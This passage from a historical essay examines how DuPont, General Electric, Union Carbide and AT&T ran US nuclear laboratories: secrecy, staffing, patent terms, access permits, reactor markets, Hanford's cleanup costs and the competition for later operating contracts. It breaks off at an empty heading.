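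Reviewers also had to consider where a paper came from. If a university published a measurement, foreign readers might attribute it to curiosity, but the same measurement from Los Alamos might reveal what the weapons designers were working on. For the electromagnetic process used at Y-12, the origin of the information eventually became the main secret. The government released the underlying physics of electrical discharges in 1946. By 1952, according to Galison, scientists could publish engineering designs for a single separating unit as long as they did not identify it as part of the Oak Ridge plant.

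Galison thinks any such system faces a dilemma. Classifying a whole field obstructs industry and the government's own laboratories, but removing only the vital facts also works poorly because they are hard to separate from the theories and techniques around them. His best example is isotope separation. The government let companies and universities develop new methods openly until a method looked capable of producing useful quantities, and then classified it. By then, researchers had published articles on the technique, students had learned it and businesses were using it.

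### Who kept the records

The government also controlled the records. Sandia's contract, for example, let the AEC demand the laboratory's records at any time. In principle, this meant that a new operator could start with the old one's files, and that a departing company could not keep classified records for use in its own laboratories.

The control was incomplete, at least in DuPont's case. Greenewalt's project diary and many files from DuPont's nuclear work are now in the Hagley Library in Wilmington, Delaware, where the company had its headquarters. *Making the Invisible Engineer Visible* (Johnston, 2011) draws on them.

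### DuPont's TNX division

DuPont put the plutonium project in its explosives department because that department already handled the company's military contracts. Roger Fulling, who managed the supply of equipment to Hanford, guessed that TNX stood for something like "Technical Experimental" (*Roger Fulling's Interview*, Voices of the Manhattan Project). In the same interview, he recalled that the board told every department head that the project concerned the whole company.

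Many of the people who led the work at Hanford therefore came from other departments. DuPont also took managers from the explosives plants it was still building for the Army. Fulling said the company could spare them because each senior superintendent had two or three trainees who could take over. DuPont's research laboratory, the Experimental Station, had grown rapidly after the success of nylon, and a recollection quoted by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History describes it as "a great hiring ground for the Manhattan Project".

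DuPont had few physicists to transfer, so it wanted scientists from the Chicago laboratory to become company employees at Hanford, but most refused. Samuel Allison, their director, explained in March 1944 that they regarded the process as a great achievement of physics and would lose prestige by taking junior posts in a chemical company. They also thought that working at Hanford would hurt their chances of a university job. Allison proposed lending them to DuPont instead. One of the younger scientists later said that they had also wanted to close the pay gap with DuPont's engineers. In the end, half of Hanford's physics section had worked for the Chicago laboratory.

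During the design work, Greenewalt tried to keep his engineers apart from the physicists in Chicago. He left most of the engineers in Wilmington and used a few "leg men" to carry information back and forth. He did this less for secrecy than to keep the physicists from intimidating the junior engineers.

During the war, Greenewalt also considered whether DuPont should keep a small group working on atomic research afterwards. He thought the company had special knowledge of an important new field, and that publishing papers in it might help with recruitment and relations with universities. But he expected good physicists to be hard to find, and could not foresee any commercial use except perhaps in luminous or sterilising paints. DuPont decided that nylon and other synthetic fibres and films were a better investment. It left the field in 1946 and did not return until the AEC asked it to survey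 plutonium chemistry in late 1948, so for those two years it had no secret nuclear work to keep apart from its commercial research.

### Knolls and General Electric's own laboratory

General Electric kept its secret and open work much closer together. By the end of the war its Research Laboratory had a nuclear group of about a dozen scientists and engineers, and some of the laboratory's veterans joined the Knolls laboratory. In 1950 the Research Laboratory moved into a new building, also at the Knolls, which put the two laboratories near each other.

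They also drew on the same pool of recruits. In late 1945 Guy Suits, the Research Laboratory's director, sent recruiters to Los Alamos, Chicago and other wartime laboratories. By March 1946 he had hired 60 scientists, including 20 from the Manhattan Project. Suits attracted Henry Hurwitz, a young theorist at Los Alamos, who recalled that General Electric hired him to do high-energy physics. Hurwitz joined the theory group at Knolls, where the work soon turned to submarine reactors. Hans Bethe, Ernest Lawrence and Eugene Wigner, three of the country's leading physicists, came to Schenectady as consultants to teach the new staff about nuclear power.

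Not everyone wanted to move into secret work. Volney Wilson had helped build the first reactor in Chicago and joined General Electric hoping to put atomic energy to peaceful use. Within two years the company was moving him back to military projects. Wilson, who still considered himself a pacifist, wrote Suits a letter he described as "a big, long nasty letter" and prepared to resign. Suits told him to take as much time as he wanted to read and choose something else to do, and Wilson stayed.

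Wise, a historian on General Electric's staff, writes that the company had intended Knolls to be an arm of its Research Laboratory. On that view, the arrangement was meant to bring the two into close contact. Secrecy rules could limit what people at Knolls told scientists at the Research Laboratory, but General Electric had good reason to want the two groups to know each other.

### Oak Ridge and Sandia

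Union Carbide did both classified and open work in the same organisation. Its biologists at Oak Ridge published their findings, its reactor engineers could publish only some of theirs, and its two factories were secret. Much of the separation that distance provided at Sandia therefore had to come from review before publication and control over who entered which building.

Two schools at Oak Ridge had very different admission rules. The Institute of Nuclear Studies taught people to use radioisotopes, one of the least secret subjects, and occasionally admitted Canadian and British students after investigating them. The School of Reactor Technology, which opened in 1950, took only vetted American citizens sponsored by the AEC or companies with AEC contracts.

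AT&T separated its classified work from its open research more than the other companies did. Sandia was in New Mexico, Bell Laboratories was on the East Coast, and very few of Sandia's employees came from the Bell System. But those few held many of the top posts, so management methods passed freely between the Bell System and Sandia. The staff numbers do not measure how much technical knowledge borrowed specialists took back to the Bell System. Bell Laboratories' own work was not all open either, because the Bell System also did other work for the military.

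| | Where the secret work was | Organisation | Who did it | What crossed the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DuPont, 1942–1946 | Hanford, with design in Wilmington | Division of the explosives department | Staff from across the company, with physicists on loan from Chicago | Managers and engineers, who returned to commercial work |
| Knolls | Near Schenectady, beside the company's open laboratory from 1950 | Government laboratory run directly by General Electric | Company veterans and new recruits | Staff, office space, consultants |
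| Oak Ridge | At the same sites as open research | Union Carbide and its subsidiary | Mostly staff already there | University visitors, reviewed papers |
| Sandia | New Mexico, far from Bell Laboratories | Separate corporation | Mostly staff already there, under Bell managers | Managers, borrowed specialists, business methods |

### A scientific community with clearances

Scientists who could not publish openly still wanted colleagues to read and criticise their work. Westwick (2000), in *Secret Science*, describes a "classified community" in the national laboratories, with its own secret conferences, publications and interlocking committees. He argues that American scientists accepted secrecy as a practical and patriotic adjustment to the Cold War.

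This community had a secret journal, *Nuclear Science and Technology*. The Atomic Energy Commission notified readers that during 1956 the journal would appear every two months as a Secret publication, with separate extracts for people who had only the lower "L" clearance. It also acknowledged that so much information had recently become public that the journal might no longer be necessary.

Companies took part as well as government laboratories. The School of Reactor Technology's class of 1953–54 had 80 students, including five from Westinghouse and three from its main rival, General Electric, though the two companies would later compete to sell reactors. Harvey Brooks, a theorist at Knolls, sat on a subcommittee that advised the AEC on which reactor information to declassify. DuPont and General Electric also agreed to support a joint training school at Hanford, although DuPont's engineers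 saw the site as a plant for making a chemical and General Electric's saw the reactor itself as a product, like a generator or a transformer.

Some members of the community had more trouble getting information than others. In November 1950 C. W. J. Wende, who was designing the Savannah River reactors for DuPont, visited Knolls and was surprised at how little information he could get. General Electric had given its engineers a course several years earlier, and Wende found that much of the material was not available in organised form anywhere else. Although he had worked at Hanford and DuPont was building reactors for the AEC, he still had to ask the AEC for a selection of basic documents and for permission to set up a classified information service.

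Readers with security clearances were also a poor substitute for the wider scientific profession. The Los Alamos Study Group, which campaigns against nuclear weapons, reproduces an account in which many scientists at Los Alamos and Sandia said that secret work had cut them off from mainstream research. Some academics refused to send them early copies of papers. Most of these scientists regretted that their secret research had done nothing to advance their fields. The source is hostile to the laboratories, but the complaint is credible because the scientists were describing their own careers.

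In August 1955, at a United Nations conference in Geneva, the United States and other countries released a great deal of reactor research that had been secret months before. Publishers and universities quickly started journals and courses. Until then, people had learned nuclear engineering mainly by working for the government or one of its contractors.

### What secrecy cost

Some of the harm from secrecy was immediate. During the war, TIME reported that so little new research was being done outside the secret projects that the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, had gone from two issues a month to one. Secrecy was only part of the reason, since many physicists had also left their usual research for war work.

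Secrecy also caused people to repeat work. The United States would not tell its Canadian and British allies how it extracted plutonium from used fuel. One of the senior staff at Chalk River, the Canadian reactor laboratory, complained in an unsigned memorandum that about 40 people there had to do what several thousand had already done for the Americans.

Tolman's committee thought that close control of scientific information might make sense if war was likely within five or ten years, but warned that it would "weaken us disastrously" in perhaps twenty. According to Galison, a Defense Department panel argued in 1970 that the United States had done best in fields that it had opened up, such as transistors, computers, microwave electronics and, from the mid-1950s, nuclear reactors. This is some evidence that openness helped, but these fields also had large commercial markets, which would have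 attracted money and talent anyway.

Galison also claims that secrecy protected bad projects from criticism. One of his examples is the nuclear-powered aircraft that Oak Ridge worked on, which he thinks rested on faulty assumptions and could not have survived open international review. He may be right, but open review does not always stop a project that the military wants, and Oak Ridge got some useful research out of this one.

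Nobody has a good estimate of the total cost, and many of the relevant documents are still secret. Galison wrote in 2004 that the whole government had classified 1.6 billion historically valuable pages that were at least 25 years old, and that officials had released 1.1 billion of them. Company-run laboratories are also a small part of the best-known scholarship. Hoddeson (2004), in *The National Labs*, reviews Westwick's history of six national laboratories, of which only Oak Ridge was run by a company.

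### Did the arrangement protect open research?

One argument for having companies run separate government laboratories is that this kept secrecy out of the companies' own laboratories. General Electric is the best example. Its Research Laboratory grew from 630 employees in 1945 to 950 in 1951, while Knolls was growing nearby. In 1947 its scientists were the first to observe synchrotron radiation, the light that fast electrons give off when a magnetic field bends their path. They found a reliable way to make diamonds in 1954, and in 1960 Ivar Giaever made a discovery about superconductors that later won him a share of a Nobel Prize. Volney Wilson's story also suggests that a company with separate open research could give a good scientist who objected to weapons work something else to do.

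But the separation may not have caused these successes. Wise gives other reasons for the laboratory's growth, including the arrival of scientists leaving wartime projects and a new funding system. From 1946 General Electric charged each of its businesses a small percentage of sales to pay for research, so the laboratory no longer had to persuade them one at a time to fund it. This money came to cover about two-thirds of the laboratory's spending. Much of the rest came from the federal government, so the laboratory still did government work even with Knolls next door.

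Bell Laboratories is an even less clear example. It produced the transistor in 1947, before AT&T took on Sandia, and continued to do both open research and military development on the East Coast. Running Sandia kept nuclear weapons work at a distance, but Bell Laboratories still had to keep secrets because AT&T had other defence contracts. The arrangement was clearly compatible with excellent open research. Showing that it protected that research would require comparing these companies with similar ones that did nuclear work in their own laboratories. The Atomic Energy Act made that comparison almost impossible because it required the government to own the most important facilities.

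### Did it drain the companies of people and knowledge?

The opposite complaint is that companies lost their best people to secret work and got little in return. This was true of DuPont during the war, when managers left its explosives plants and researchers left the Experimental Station for secret work. But most of the loss was temporary. Greenewalt, for example, spent the war on plutonium and became DuPont's president in 1948. The standard history of DuPont's research, by David Hounshell and John Smith, is of limited help in judging how much the diversion hurt the company. Johnston notes that Hounshell says relatively little about the nuclear engineers as a profession. DuPont's own chief executive also came up with the idea that led to the book, according to Hagley's *David A. Hounshell and John K. Smith research notes*, though that does not make its findings wrong.

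The effect on General Electric's own research is harder to judge. By 1950 Knolls had about 1,000 employees, slightly more than the company's Research Laboratory, and some of the scientists at Knolls would presumably have done good commercial or basic research instead. But Knolls also brought people to Schenectady who might never have come otherwise, and the government paid them. AT&T sent so few people to Sandia that their number alone can hardly have weakened Bell Laboratories, although losing even a few of its best managers might have mattered.

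Losing knowledge was a more serious problem than losing staff, and it mainly affected companies that left. DuPont built the first large reactors, but when it returned to design new ones in 1950, most of its senior nuclear people had been out of touch for four years. The AEC's laboratories had advanced in secret, and DuPont's engineers had no open journals or university courses to help them catch up. The School of Reactor Technology accepted only one of the company's first seven candidates, Harry Kamack, who had worked on the wartime project. Few of the company's staff knew enough mathematics and physics for the course.

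## Who could use the inventions and know-how?

The government took control of most inventions from its nuclear plants and laboratories, while the companies kept what their people had learned. That experience turned out to be worth more than the patents, which lawyers had argued over at length. A company could not legally make plutonium for itself, so a patent on a plutonium process was of little use to it, but an engineer who had helped to design one reactor could help to design another for a paying customer.

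### Patent terms during the war

Some of the first government contracts for atomic research let the contractor own its inventions and gave the government a licence to use them for defence. In the summer of 1942, President Roosevelt directed officials to control the project through patents as far as possible. According to the Manhattan District, government lawyers then renegotiated the earlier contracts so that an official would decide who owned each invention, and backdated the change.

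Companies that brought expertise wanted something in return, so the Army distinguished between uses in atomic energy and uses elsewhere. If a company improved a vacuum pump while building a uranium plant, the government could take the patent and control the pump's use in atomic work, but the company kept the right to sell the pump to food manufacturers. The more the government had to share secret knowledge with a company, the fewer rights the company kept. It might get only a non-exclusive licence, which would let it use the invention but not stop competitors from using it too.

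| Contract | Who decided on ownership | What the company was entitled to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Wartime production, mainly using the company's own expertise | Government | Sole licence outside atomic energy, apart from the government's own use |
| Wartime production, with much secret knowledge from the government | Government | Non-exclusive licence outside atomic energy |
| Wartime research | Government | Nothing automatically |
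| DuPont at Hanford, 1942 | Government | Nothing |
| General Electric's special clause, in three wartime contracts | Depended on the invention's importance to the project | Ownership of the unimportant inventions, and a licence for the others |
| AT&T at Sandia, 1949 | AEC | Non-exclusive licence to the government's patents from Sandia |

DuPont's contract for Hanford paid a fee of one dollar, and the company wanted little to do with patents there. It refused to take responsibility for reporting inventions. Before any of its employees signed a patent application, it wanted someone from the University of Chicago to state formally that the invention was the employee's and not the university's. This was sensible because some of the Chicago scientists already suspected DuPont of trying to monopolise the industry. DuPont's other contracts with the project contained the standard patent clauses.

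General Electric bargained harder. It wanted to own any invention that did not matter to the project, and got this right in three contracts before accepting the standard terms. By then, some of the Army's local engineers had copied General Electric's clause into other contracts because they thought it had become the standard one.

Union Carbide is not on the Manhattan District's list of exceptions. It therefore presumably accepted a standard clause for K-25, probably with a non-exclusive licence outside atomic energy, because the government had to teach it a great deal about separating uranium.

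Furman reports that at Sandia, Western Electric gave the government a permanent, royalty-free licence to use the company's own patents in the laboratory's atomic weapons. In return, AT&T could use the government's patents from Sandia, but so could any competitor the government licensed.

### Patents on things nobody could sell

By the end of 1946 the Manhattan District's patent staff had recorded 5,600 inventions, including the atomic bomb, and approved 2,100 of them for patent applications, almost all of which were to stay secret. Captain Robert Lavender, who ran the patent work, told puzzled senators that the government wanted to file first because outsiders would start applying as soon as they heard about the bomb. Newman and Miller remarked in *Patents and Atomic Energy* that anyone who built an atomic bomb privately would certainly be liable to a civil suit.

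The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 removed much of the need for these precautions. It abolished patents on inventions useful only for making fissionable material or atomic weapons, and promised compensation to anyone who lost one. Patents on inventions that also had ordinary uses remained valid for those uses. For example, the owner of a pump patent could still stop a rival from selling the pump to a dairy, but not from supplying it to Oak Ridge under an AEC licence. Scientists could also build patented equipment for their own nuclear research without the patent owner's permission.

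The House of Representatives had tried to keep ordinary patents in atomic energy, which normally require the inventor to publish the details, even though it also voted for the death penalty for revealing the same kind of information. Newman and Miller thought the final Act took little of practical value from inventors, because only the government could use a plutonium plant or a bomb. Newman was partly defending his own work, since he had been counsel to the Senate committee that handled the Act, but the point seems right.

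According to the Justice Department (1957), the Act made patents available to the government and to every firm with an AEC licence, even outside the military field. The AEC still negotiated the details with each operator, and it told Congress in January 1951 that it adapted the patent clause to each cost-reimbursement contract (Atomic Energy Commission, 1951). But whatever clauses General Electric and Union Carbide obtained after the war, neither could use patents to keep competitors out of the main atomic processes.

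### The industrial advisers complain

Companies outside the programme were more worried about access to information. In October 1947 the AEC appointed an Industrial Advisory Group to find ways to get private industry to support atomic energy, according to Physics Today's *AEC News* (1949). James Parker, president of the electricity company Detroit Edison, chaired the group. Its *Report to the United States Atomic Energy Commission* is dated 15 December 1948.

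The group strongly criticised secrecy. TIME reported its complaint that businessmen often did not know how or where to get even basic information. The group argued that industry could not help the AEC until the AEC told industry much more. It also said that the AEC's contracts were vague and that the AEC's scientists wanted to supervise everything. It thought the AEC should set an objective and let a company choose how to reach it. AT&T got much the same freedom at Sandia a few months later.

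An AEC employee replied that industry was "drooling" to get hold of atomic processes. Parker's group had an interest in the matter, but it admitted that atomic energy offered limited commercial opportunities compared with other fields. Major companies planned to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on research that year, none of it on atomic energy.

Companies already in the programme had a clear advantage. TIME calculated that General Electric and Union Carbide's subsidiary held almost half, by value, of the AEC's contracts with major companies. Contractors' staff could learn things that a competitor might not even know to ask about. Isaac Harter of the boiler maker Babcock & Wilcox, a member of Parker's group, said that an atomic process had given him an idea that helped his company improve its method of casting steel. A patent licence would not have given him that idea, because he had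 to see the process first.

A second committee, whose members came from technical societies and the business press, reached a more reassuring conclusion. Its working group looked through secret patent files and studied the electromagnetic method of separating uranium. Physics Today's *AEC Group Reports* (1951) quotes the committee's finding that there was no "huge amount" of secret information of value to industry. This does not really contradict Parker, because electricity companies wanted to know how to build and run reactors, and little of that would have been in patent files or uranium plant records.

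### Opening the files

In 1950 some companies offered to pay for reactors that would produce both electricity and plutonium. The AEC responded by letting groups of manufacturers and electricity companies study its reactor technology under special agreements. *Part IV* of a government progress report from early 1954 counts twelve such groups, up from eight a few months before. Companies outside these groups did not have this access. At hearings in 1953, firms told Congress that they could make progress only if it relaxed the restrictions on data (Walker, 2000, *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946-1999*).

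Congress did so in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which also let companies own reactors, though not yet the fuel. Many Democrats feared that this would "give away" technology the public had paid for. The debate included one of the longest filibusters in the Senate's history, according to *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984* (Holl, Anders and Buck, 1986). The Republican president, Eisenhower, had also warned in February 1954 that the few companies with access to the programme as contractors might build up a patent monopoly and shut out newcomers. Congress wrote into the Act that atomic energy should "strengthen free competition in private enterprise", and for five years it allowed the AEC to make owners license important civilian patents to others.

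The Act also settled who owned new inventions in atomic energy. The AEC could claim an invention that a company made under an AEC contract, but not one that the company made in its own reactor with only an AEC licence to operate, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Interpretation of section 152 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954* explains. An idea from General Electric's work at Knolls would therefore normally belong to the government, while an idea from a reactor the company had paid for could belong to the company. The boundary was not always obvious. In *Piper v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1974), the Court of Customs and Patent Appeals reversed a ruling that would have given the AEC a patent that the inventors' side also claimed.

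To open its files, the AEC issued access permits. A permit let a private firm or individual see secret information on civilian uses of atomic energy, provided that the people who would read it had security clearances. The Atomic Energy Commission (1956) reported very rapid growth in the first half of that year:

| Total to date | 31 December 1955 | 30 June 1956 |
|---|---|---|
| Access permits in force | 602 | 912 |
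| Requests for "L" clearances (lower level) | 2,109 | 4,244 |
| Requests for "Q" clearances (higher level) | 632 | 2,533 |
| Confidential reports bought | 2,188 | 11,329 |
| Secret reports bought | 437 | 1,984 |
| Classified visits to AEC sites | 838 | 1,351 |

Most of these firms did not intend to build reactors. The permit holders in June 1956 included 160 electricity companies and their associates, 128 consultants and 48 insurance organisations. But 72 were interested in making whole reactors, up from 40 six months earlier, and 193 in making parts such as fuel elements and pumps. The AEC also reviewed more than 30,000 technical reports and found it could declassify nearly 11,000 of them entirely. It let firms with clearances pay to use government equipment that they could not find elsewhere.

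By 1956 a company new to the field could read much of what General Electric and Westinghouse had read. But it still had few people who had built a reactor, and the two contractors had been training such people at public expense for years.

### Did General Electric and Westinghouse gain a lead?

Westinghouse's government work led directly to its commercial reactors. At Bettis, a government laboratory near Pittsburgh, the company developed the pressurised-water reactor for the submarine Nautilus and started on a larger one for an aircraft carrier. After the Eisenhower administration cancelled the carrier reactor in 1953, the AEC had Westinghouse turn the design into a power station at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, which opened in 1957. The government owned the reactor, and the local electricity company provided the site, ran the station and bought the power. Westinghouse had designed the country's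 first large nuclear power station under a government contract, and it went on to sell a pressurised-water reactor to the Yankee Atomic Electric Company in Massachusetts.

General Electric's route was less direct, because Knolls designed naval reactors and the company's commercial design was a boiling-water reactor, a type that the AEC's Argonne laboratory had tested in Idaho. General Electric did not take a Knolls design to market, but it had a large staff who understood reactors and its own money to spend. In May 1956 it received a permit to build an experimental boiling-water reactor at a company laboratory in California. It used this reactor to work out details of the one it was building for Commonwealth Edison at Dresden, near Chicago.

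Meanwhile General Electric continued to work for the government. TIME's *Atomic Energy* reported in the late 1950s that the company was doing $80 million a year of this work on an atomic aircraft engine in Ohio, and that Knolls was designing the two reactors for the submarine Triton. Ralph Cordiner, the company's head, proposed that the whole industry concentrate on General Electric's boiling-water reactor instead of dividing its efforts among at least a dozen designs. He wanted to build 25 small plants and five larger ones, and thought nuclear power could compete with the most expensive coal and oil within six years.

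Nobody accepted the plan. John McCone of the AEC objected that it was too early to commit entirely to one type of reactor. Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, thought the government should pay for the first two or three generations of reactors because private firms had too little incentive. But TIME wrote that even half of what Cordiner wanted might give General Electric enough experience to "forge far ahead" of its competitors.

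The big orders came a few years later. In December 1963 a New Jersey electricity company ordered a General Electric reactor for Oyster Creek, expecting it to be cheaper than coal. Between 1963 and 1966, according to *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power*, General Electric and Westinghouse promoted nuclear power by selling complete plants at a fixed price. Both companies lost a lot of money on these plants but established themselves in the market. Of the 104 power reactors operating in the United States around 2010, Westinghouse had supplied 48 and General Electric 35.

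Government work clearly helped General Electric and Westinghouse sell reactors, but it cannot be the whole explanation for their success. DuPont built the reactors at Hanford and Savannah River but never sold one. Union Carbide ran Oak Ridge, where engineers built several types of reactor, but did not become a manufacturer. General Electric and Westinghouse were already the main suppliers of turbines and generators to electricity companies, so they had the customers, the salesmen and a reason to use what they had learned. They probably would have been strong competitors even if the government had hired someone else to run Knolls and Bettis, though they would have started later and spent more of their own money.

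They did not shut everybody else out, either. In 1956 the AEC issued its first two permits for large private power reactors, one for Dresden and the other for Consolidated Edison of New York, which had chosen Babcock & Wilcox. The government remained concerned, and the AEC and the Justice Department later commissioned a study of the market, Arthur D. Little's *Competition in nuclear power supply industry*.

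### A clean room from Sandia

An invention could leave a secret laboratory much more easily if it revealed nothing about weapons. Around 1960 Sandia had trouble with dust in small, precise weapon parts. Existing clean rooms did not help enough, because air swirled in them and kept the dust moving. Willis Whitfield, a Sandia physicist, designed a room in which filtered air carried the dust out by flowing steadily in one direction, which engineers call laminar flow.

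Furman explains that under the 1949 contract, Sandia had to give the AEC full information about any invention, and the AEC decided whether to apply for a patent. Sandia's employees signed agreements accepting this, and anyone who wanted a patent in his own name needed a waiver. The government owned the patent on Whitfield's clean room, which was issued in November 1964.

The AEC generally licensed its patents to American firms without charging royalties. Electronics manufacturers, hospitals and the space programme soon adopted Sandia's clean-room design. AT&T could use it too, since Western Electric made delicate electronic parts, but running Sandia gave the company no right to keep the design from its competitors. Clean rooms could become common without revealing the parts that Sandia assembled in them.

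### The laws of the 1980s and AT&T's new contract

Free licences worked well for the clean room because firms could copy it without much further development. They work less well when a company must spend heavily to turn an invention into a product, since competitors with the same licence can copy the result. To give inventors more reason to develop their inventions, Congress passed the Bayh-Dole Act in 1980, which let universities, other non-profits and small businesses own many of those made with federal funds. A 1984 law extended this to non-profit operators of government laboratories, with exceptions for weapons and naval reactor work.

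The Department of Energy (1995) rewrote its patent rules to reflect these laws. According to a later department notice, it adopted one clause for non-profit operators, giving them ownership of their inventions, and another for companies operating for profit. The University of California could therefore hope to gain more from inventions at its laboratories than AT&T could at Sandia, even though AT&T had factories and the university did not.

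A 1949 ban on profiting from most sales to Sandia kept AT&T from using its control of the laboratory to create business for itself. By 1983, AT&T was about to lose its local telephone companies and enter new markets, and Sandia was a large buyer of equipment. The contract that took effect on 1 October 1983 therefore dropped the ban and let AT&T sell to Sandia with the government's approval.

Furman called this the most significant change to the contract in the laboratory's history. She also noted that AT&T was for the first time showing interest in using Sandia's technology. But in 1988 she found that neither the new patent laws nor the end of the ban had made much difference at Sandia.

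## Who answered for accidents, pollution and cost, and what changed?

The government has paid nearly all the costs, including those of accidents and pollution. The original contracts made it responsible for losses, and it still owned the land, the buildings and the waste when the companies left. Since then, operating contractors have moved from doing the work as a public service to competing for it and earning a fee. They can lose part of the fee if they perform badly, but they have rarely lost much.

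### Hanford's bill

Extracting plutonium at Hanford left radioactive waste, which the operators stored in tanks. In April 2025 the Department of Energy estimated that finishing the site's cleanup would cost between $364 billion and $589.4 billion and last until 2086, according to the trade publication Exchange Monitor. The department had already spent $65 billion. Even the low estimate is about a thousand times what the original plant cost, ignoring inflation, though it also covers what later operators left behind.

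The estimated cost of cleaning up Hanford was $107 billion in 2016. In 2019 the department raised it to between $323 billion and $677 billion, according to an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) briefing paper (2025). The upper figure has since fallen, which Cary's *Up to $590 billion still needed to clean up Hanford Site* connects with an agreement between the department and Washington State. In March the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported in *Nuclear Waste Cleanup* (2026) that setting Hanford's remaining low-activity waste in grout, a kind of cement, might save up to $210 billion. The report adds that officials at several sites have not yet chosen a final cleanup method, so the real cost is still unknown.

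The terms that DuPont and General Electric negotiated left this bill with the government. That seems unfair to taxpayers, though the government had also decided how much plutonium it wanted and how soon. In 1947 an AEC official complained that General Electric was putting houses and waste tanks ahead of production, so the customer was urging the operator to care less about waste. This was only one official, but the contract helps explain the complaint. Because General Electric got its costs back, it gained nothing by saving money on tanks and lost nothing if they later leaked. It had no financial reason to be careless or careful, and every reason to follow the AEC's requests, which were mostly for plutonium.

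Secrecy made this harder for outsiders to question. The amount of waste would probably have revealed roughly how much plutonium Hanford was making, and production figures were among the secrets Tolman's committee wanted to keep longest. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 generally lets the department regulate its own defence sites and radioactive waste, according to GAO. For a long time, the agency that ordered the plutonium also regulated the plant and insured the operator.

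A 1976 law on hazardous waste, which the EPA and authorised states enforce, gave outsiders some power. When hazardous waste is mixed with radioactive material, the law still applies to the hazardous part. In 1989 the department set up an Office of Environmental Management to clean up the old sites, and it still has 15 to finish. In April 2026 the office put the remaining cost at $641 billion to $840 billion, according to GAO's *DOE Contracting* (2026). At its present budget of about $8 billion a year, the office would need eighty years to cover even the lower figure.

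### Old buildings at Y-12

Y-12 still processes uranium in Building 9212, which dates from the Manhattan Project and is well past its design life. It also processes lithium for weapons in Manhattan Project-era buildings that "pose operational and worker safety risks" (Williams, 2026, *Testimony Statement of The Honorable Brandon M. Williams*). Williams heads the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons. He told Congress that decades of underinvestment after the Cold War had degraded the country's weapons factories.

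The history of Y-12 supports the contractors' argument that the government controls the budget. Tennessee Eastman, Union Carbide, Martin Marietta and others have run the plant. Each could repair its old buildings, but none could replace them until Congress approved the money.

Congress has now voted a lot of money, but the replacement is late and over budget. NNSA is building a Uranium Processing Facility at Y-12, which Williams said was more than 79 percent complete in April 2026. GAO's *Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2026) examined 16 of NNSA's large construction projects and found that between 2023 and June 2025 their combined cost overrun had grown from $2.1 billion to $4.8 billion and their combined delay from 9 years to 30. Two buildings of the Uranium Processing Facility accounted for about 80 percent of the overrun, or roughly $3.8 billion, and 40 percent of the delay.

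NNSA often blamed inadequate project management by the operating contractors. It also cited higher prices and poor work by suppliers and subcontractors, whom the operating contractors were supposed to supervise. Williams referred to "embarrassing schedule delays and cost overruns". He ordered a new design for a lithium plant at Y-12 after the cost and schedule grew unacceptably.

The government neglected the buildings, and contractors then mismanaged much of their replacement. Under cost reimbursement, the government pays for both. Y-12's workers also have to stay in the old buildings longer.

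### From public service to competition

AT&T had to be persuaded to take on Sandia, and accepted no fee. Martin Marietta replaced it in 1993 and became part of Lockheed Martin two years later. By 2014 the contract was worth around $25 million a year to Lockheed Martin, according to GovConWire (2014), a news site for government contractors.

Lockheed wanted to keep the Sandia contract, whereas AT&T had worried in 1949 about seeming to want the job. The department announced in 2011 that it would invite other companies to bid, but then extended Lockheed's contract several times. In 2014 its inspector general reported that Lockheed had used taxpayers' money to lobby for an extension without competition. Lockheed and its subsidiary, Sandia Corporation, paid $4.8 million, about what the contract brought in every ten weeks.

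In December 2016 NNSA finally chose a subsidiary of the industrial manufacturer Honeywell, and the subsidiary took over the following May. The award was worth $2.6 billion a year for up to ten years, according to the Universities Research Association, one of Honeywell's partners in the bid, but Honeywell keeps only its fee.

The University of California ran Los Alamos from the war until 2006, when a for-profit consortium took over. In 2018 NNSA replaced the consortium with Triad National Security, which belongs to the University of California, Texas A&M University and the non-profit Battelle. The government has therefore not moved steadily towards commercial operators.

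The Department of Energy's *DOE/NNSA Site Facility Management Contracts* (2026) lists the operators as of July 2026. The main ones at the sites in this history are:

| Site | Operator | Owners | Current contract ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanford, central plateau cleanup | Central Plateau Cleanup Company | Amentum, Fluor, Atkins | December 2029 |
| Hanford, tank waste | Hanford Tank Waste Operations & Closure | BWXT, Amentum, Fluor | February 2034 |
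| Oak Ridge National Laboratory | UT-Battelle | University of Tennessee, Battelle | March 2030 |
| Y-12 | Consolidated Nuclear Security | Bechtel, Leidos, ATK Launch Systems, SOC | September 2027 |
| Knolls (run jointly with Bettis) | Fluor Marine Propulsion | Fluor | September 2028 |
| Sandia | National Technology and Engineering Solutions of Sandia | Honeywell | April 2027 |
| Los Alamos | Triad National Security | Battelle, University of California, Texas A&M | October 2028 |

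DuPont, General Electric, Union Carbide and AT&T no longer run these laboratories. Many of their successors are engineering and defence firms that specialise in government contracts, and some contractors are involved in several. Fluor has a share in at least six of the contracts on the department's list, and Battelle runs or helps to run seven laboratories.

This changes what a company has to lose. DuPont worried about harming the reputation that helped it sell nylon and paint. A firm like Fluor needs a good record to win its next government contract. That could be an even stronger reason to perform well, but only if the government can actually replace the firm.

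Replacing a contractor has proved difficult. NNSA awarded a joint venture of Fluor and Amentum a contract worth up to $28 billion over ten years to run its main production sites. It then cancelled the award and kept the Bechtel-led incumbent, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA kills controversial award to manage main weapons production sites*. Congressional committees and companies have complained about slow competitions and abrupt cancellations, according to Exchange Monitor's *GAO says more work needed on DOE procurements*.

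NNSA has eight main contracts, and six of them were due to expire in 2026 and 2027. It decided it could not run so many competitions at once, partly because bidders would struggle to find enough good managers. According to NNSA's *National Nuclear Security Administration System of Management and Operating Contracts*, it now plans to hold one competition every other year. It has also made some contracts longer, and the one for Pantex, a weapons plant in Texas, could last 20 years. NNSA provisionally plans to hold the next competition for Sandia in 2036, though the Secretary of Energy would first have to approve another extension of Honeywell's contract.

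There are good reasons for this, because weapons programmes take many years and changing operators disrupts them. When NNSA extended Honeywell's contract to April 2027, it gave continuity as the most important reason (NNSA (2022)). But a contractor that expects to stay for twenty years has less fear of losing the contract after a bad year, so the main penalty left is a cut to its annual fee.

### How much can a contractor lose?

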